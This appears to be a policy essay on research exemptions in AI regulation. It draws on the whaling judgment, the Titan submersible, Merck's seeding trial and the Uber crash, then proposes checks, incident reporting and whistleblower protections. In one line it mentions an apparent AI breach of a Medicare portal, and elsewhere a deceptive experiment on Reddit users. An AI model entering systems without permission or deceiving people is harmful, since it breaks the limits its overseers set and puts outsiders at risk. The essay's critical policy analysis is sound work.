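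An experiment could partly answer whether reputation delays scrutiny. Researchers could show journalists or officials the same warning about an AI system, describing its maker to some as a "non-profit safety lab" and to others as a "software company". They could then ask each person whether they would investigate, and how soon. As with the surveys on experiment aversion, people might behave differently in a real case.

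McDonnell and King suggest that prestige probably matters most when outsiders have little information and must rely on what they already think of a company. Outsiders are in that position with unreleased AI models. But McDonnell and King's evidence comes from jurors, who have to reach a verdict on whatever the two sides present, while a regulator can often demand more documents before deciding.

Records of past incidents would be a poor substitute for an experiment, because they are more likely to include failures at well-known companies. A simple count could make a famous company look worse than an obscure one, even if the famous company's reputation had delayed the response to each warning.

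## How can a regulator tell research from an ordinary launch?

A regulator can check whether a project's size, length and design fit its stated research question. The International Court of Justice used this test in 2014 to reject Japan's research permits for whaling. The test is more reliable than asking about motives, which organisations can hide, but it requires detailed records and a lot of time. Some duties, such as reporting harm to outsiders, could apply whether or not a project counts as research.

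### Japan's whaling permits

The international whaling convention of 1946 lets a government authorise its citizens to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", free of the convention's limits. After a moratorium on commercial whaling, Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, began in 2005, and Australia sued in 2010.

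In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The court decided that the programme broadly involved research, but that its design and implementation were not reasonable given those aims. By twelve votes to four, the judges ordered Japan to revoke the programme's permits.

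The Court did not define scientific research. Australia had proposed four requirements, including peer review, but the judges thought these described good research rather than what the term meant in the treaty. They also did not rely on officials' motives or on the sale of whale meat, which the treaty allows. However, they held that a government could not fund its research by killing more whales than the research needed.

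Much of the decision depended on a comparison of Japan's targets with its catches.

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850 | 853 in the first season, about 450 in several later ones, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in total over seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan caught far fewer whales than its targets allowed, but it had never revised those targets or its aims, and said it could still get meaningful results from the smaller catches. If so, it had not needed a target of 850. By Japan's own calculations, the targets for the two larger species were too small to answer its questions. The Court found no sign that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by relying more on other methods, such as biopsies and satellite tags. The programme had no end date. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers, neither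 about its stated aims.

Judge Yusuf, one of the four dissenters, objected that reviewing a research plan was a job for the whaling commission's scientists (*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*). He also thought the majority contradicted itself by calling the work scientific research and then denying that the permits were for that purpose. But both can be true, since a company can do real research on a product while exposing far more people to it than the research requires. His first objection is stronger, although the judges mostly compared Japan's plan with Japan's own figures and conduct, which takes less expertise than judging the science.

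The judgment came almost four years after Australia sued and more than eight years after JARPA II began, and it ended only that programme. Japan started another in 2015, with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and left the whaling commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, which operated the Titan, wanted to take paying customers to great depths. In the United States, a submersible with even one paying passenger needs a Coast Guard inspection, and Coast Guard policy limits certified passenger submersibles to 150 feet. A research submersible needed only a letter from the local Coast Guard office and then faced little oversight.

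The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes how OceanGate used research status for two earlier submersibles. In 2012 the Coast Guard's Miami office refused a letter granting that status because passengers were paying, then issued one that allowed only oceanography students. OceanGate went back to the San Francisco office, where it had previously obtained a letter. It called its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", and began channeling their payments through a non-profit foundation. In 2020 customers paid $45,000 to join dives that a brochure linked to "scientific research sites". Former customers and employees told investigators that the money was purely for a ride.

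The Titan itself never had research status. OceanGate did not apply for it and did not register the craft in any country. The Coast Guard therefore did not consider its own inconsistent oversight of research submersibles a direct cause of the deaths. But it concluded that evading the rules in this way was key to how OceanGate developed the Titan's business model, which helps explain its broader finding that "allowances for scientific operations" helped the company avoid regulators.

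OceanGate's favourable reputation appears in the same finding. The company advertised its links with Boeing, NASA and the University of Washington, though Boeing and the university's laboratory stopped supporting the project. That publicity may have reassured officials, but it is weaker evidence that a good reputation protects against scrutiny than the Auckland case, where doctors admitted deferring to Herbert Green.

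OceanGate received repeated warnings about its submersible. In 2018 submersible experts drafted a letter saying that the company's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe, and its chief executive, Stockton Rush, saw the draft. In 2019 an experienced operator heard cracking on a test dive and told Rush that the hull might be defective. The director of engineering refused to approve that year's trip to the Titanic, and OceanGate fired him shortly after a crack was found. The company eventually replaced the hull. In July 2022 sensors on the new hull recorded a marked change after a dive, but nobody analysed the data properly, and the hull imploded 11 months later.

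OceanGate's liability waiver for 2023 called its submersible "experimental" three times, although US rules for commercial vessels recognise no such category. By then OceanGate had little science to support the description. Investigators found no significant scientific data from the 2022 expedition, and OceanGate had not fitted the submersible's seawater sampling bottle for the final dive.

The investigators recommended that the Coast Guard stop giving submersibles research status, revoke existing letters and inspect research submersibles under the rules for passenger vessels. This would make genuine research more expensive, but a hull failure endangers scientists as much as tourists. They also wanted the Coast Guard to review its rules for passenger submersibles, because industry leaders had said the 150-foot limit might encourage companies to evade the law. The head of the Coast Guard was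 still considering the proposals when the report came out, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025).

### A drug trial designed by a marketing department

In 1999 the drug company Merck started ADVANTAGE, a trial that compared its new painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. About 600 doctors enrolled some 5,600 patients, roughly nine each, according to MM+M. The trial had a comparison group and a scientific question, which was whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach. A leading medical journal published the results in 2003.

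*The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) used internal documents from lawsuits over Vioxx to show that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and handled the data. A seeding trial is a study meant mainly to get doctors into the habit of prescribing a drug. Merck hid this purpose from the patients, the doctors and the ethics boards. It also tracked how often the participating doctors prescribed Vioxx, according to NEJM Clinician. Merck's head of research had objected to such studies, the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported.

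Merck replied that the trial had scientific aims and that the researchers had relied on a limited selection of documents. One of the researchers, David Egilman, had also advised people who were suing Merck. But another Merck trial was already studying Vioxx's effects on the stomach, so Hill argued that ADVANTAGE was unnecessary, ABC7 New York reports. Outsiders learned the trial's purpose only after about nine years and a lawsuit. By then Merck had withdrawn Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

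The journal that had published the trial ran an editorial, *Seeding Trials* (Sox and Rennie, 2008), alongside Hill's paper. Sox and Rennie list warning signs such as a very large enrolment for a minor question, a short study of a chronic disease, and no control group, but admit that none of these proves anything alone. They also doubt that intent is the right test, since a trial that answers an important open question may be worthwhile even if the sponsor mainly wants sales. Reviewers could instead ask whether earlier trials have already answered the question.

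### Eight checks, applied to two previews

The three disputes suggest eight checks, which the table applies to two AI systems released as research previews. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, mainly so they could find and fix security flaws in software.

| Check | ChatGPT, 2022 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
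|---|---|---|
| Stated question | Broad: what are its strengths and weaknesses? | Partly: how can it help defenders? |
| Protocol written beforehand | None published | None published |
| Limited numbers | No fixed limit | Yes, selected organisations |
| End date | None | None announced |
| Consent | Users accepted terms and saw warnings | Organisations chose to join |
| Monitoring for harm | User feedback and filters, but no follow-up of users | Safety tests before release; participants could report problems |
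| Published results | No report on the preview as a study | System card at launch; Anthropic promised a report on what it learned |
| Sales do not determine the design | Doubtful: subscriptions from February 2023 | Doubtful: participants would pay after using free credits |

ChatGPT looks like an ordinary launch, though OpenAI also learned a great deal from it. It had a million users within five days. OpenAI staff later said they had not expected such demand, so the original plan may have been modest. But the whaling test also covers how a programme is carried out, and OpenAI expanded the service and began selling it within about two months. Mythos Preview is closer to a controlled trial because Anthropic chose who could use it, though it also resembles an early release to important customers.

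A large trial can be reasonable if its purpose is to find rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, they need about three million. A company could use this argument to justify a large preview, but it would have to say which faults it was looking for and how it would recognise them, and it would have to check the conversations for them.

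A regulator should ask whether the organisation would have run the same study, at the same size, if it could never sell the product, as well as counting how many checks the project passes. The question is more useful than the count. Merck's ADVANTAGE trial would have passed most of the checks, including those for a protocol and published results, but Merck would have struggled to explain why it needed 600 doctors for a question that another trial was already studying.

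Genuine scientists could also fail these checks. Exploratory work often starts without a precise question, and a small university group may not have time to write a detailed protocol. This is a good reason to apply the checks only when a project exposes outsiders to risk. Companies could learn to write convincing plans, so the regulator would need to compare each plan with what happened, as the Court did. The EU's rules for real-world tests of high-risk AI already require a plan beforehand, which would make that comparison easier.

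### Reports and investigations that ignore the label

A law could require a report whenever an AI system seriously harms someone outside the organisation that runs it, or enters their computers without permission. Officials would not have to decide first whether the system was a product or a test. This duty would have covered OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal. Küsters suggests that the EU could use its code of practice, official guidance or a separate mechanism to clarify how developers should report serious incidents in tests before release.

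The main drawback is the volume of reports. A low reporting threshold could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, as happened with cancer drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration, while a high one would miss cases like the Medicare breach. The law would also have to require monitoring, so that developers could not avoid reporting harm by not looking for it. Some details might have to stay confidential until the victim has repaired the flaw.

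Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. Several Canadian government departments dealt with OceanGate, but none was responsible for combining their information, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Titan submersible operated without oversight* (2026). Transport Canada, which oversees ship safety, knew that the Titan was operating from a Canadian port but did not know that it was unregistered. The board's full report, *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, recommends binding standards for every submersible with people aboard that operates in Canadian waters or with a Canadian support ship. Those standards would apply whether the people aboard were called passengers, scientists or mission specialists.

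A duty to investigate accidents independently also need not depend on whether a deployment is labelled research. Küsters points out that aviation investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the implosion of the Titan, an uncertified submersible, and made four recommendations to the Coast Guard in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025).

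The US National Transportation Safety Board has investigated an AI system under test without first having to settle whether it was a product. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. They blamed the distracted safety driver, and also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

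For AI, such a body would need expensive specialists and access to secret models and logs. It could investigate only a few serious cases, and the work would be slow. The Coast Guard's investigation of the Titan took two years. Investigators might also be unable to compel evidence from abroad, as the Coast Guard was when foreign witnesses held video footage. Companies may cooperate more if the findings cannot be used against them. US law generally bars Coast Guard casualty reports from civil lawsuits for this reason, but victims then have to gather their own evidence.

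### Protecting people who speak up or look for faults

The Titan case shows how legal protection for whistleblowers can fail. In February 2018 OceanGate's former director of marine operations complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency, that the company had dismissed him for raising concerns about the first hull. CBS News reports that OceanGate sued him, the agency did not investigate in time, and he withdrew the complaint because of the emotional toll. The Coast Guard called this a missed opportunity to intervene before the first hull's planned tests.

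A simple improvement would be to separate the safety warning from the employment dispute. The workplace agency now sends all such complaints from seafarers to a Coast Guard mailbox that staff monitor full time. An AI law could require officials to pass a warning to the safety regulator at once, even if a ruling on the dismissal takes years. Protection would also have to cover contractors and staff outside safety teams. For example, somebody in Merck's marketing division could have revealed the purpose of the ADVANTAGE trial long before the lawsuits did.

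Companies may object that employees could expose trade secrets or make false accusations. Confidential reports to a regulator reduce the first risk, and the law can limit protection to people who reasonably believe what they report. Regulators would still have to investigate honest mistakes, and the public may remain uninformed if a regulator does nothing about a confidential report.

Outside researchers need a different kind of protection, because testing a company's system without its permission may break its terms of use or computer crime laws. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account. A law could protect researchers from both if they avoid unnecessary damage, take only the data they need, and report serious faults promptly.

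This protection would itself be a research exemption. Somebody caught breaking into a system could claim to be testing its security, and a company would have to keep accounts open while it checked that claim. Regulators could use some of the same checks, such as whether the researcher had a clear question and did only the testing needed to answer it. The protection should not extend to secret experiments on the public, such as the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, because the people deceived would bear risks they had not accepted.
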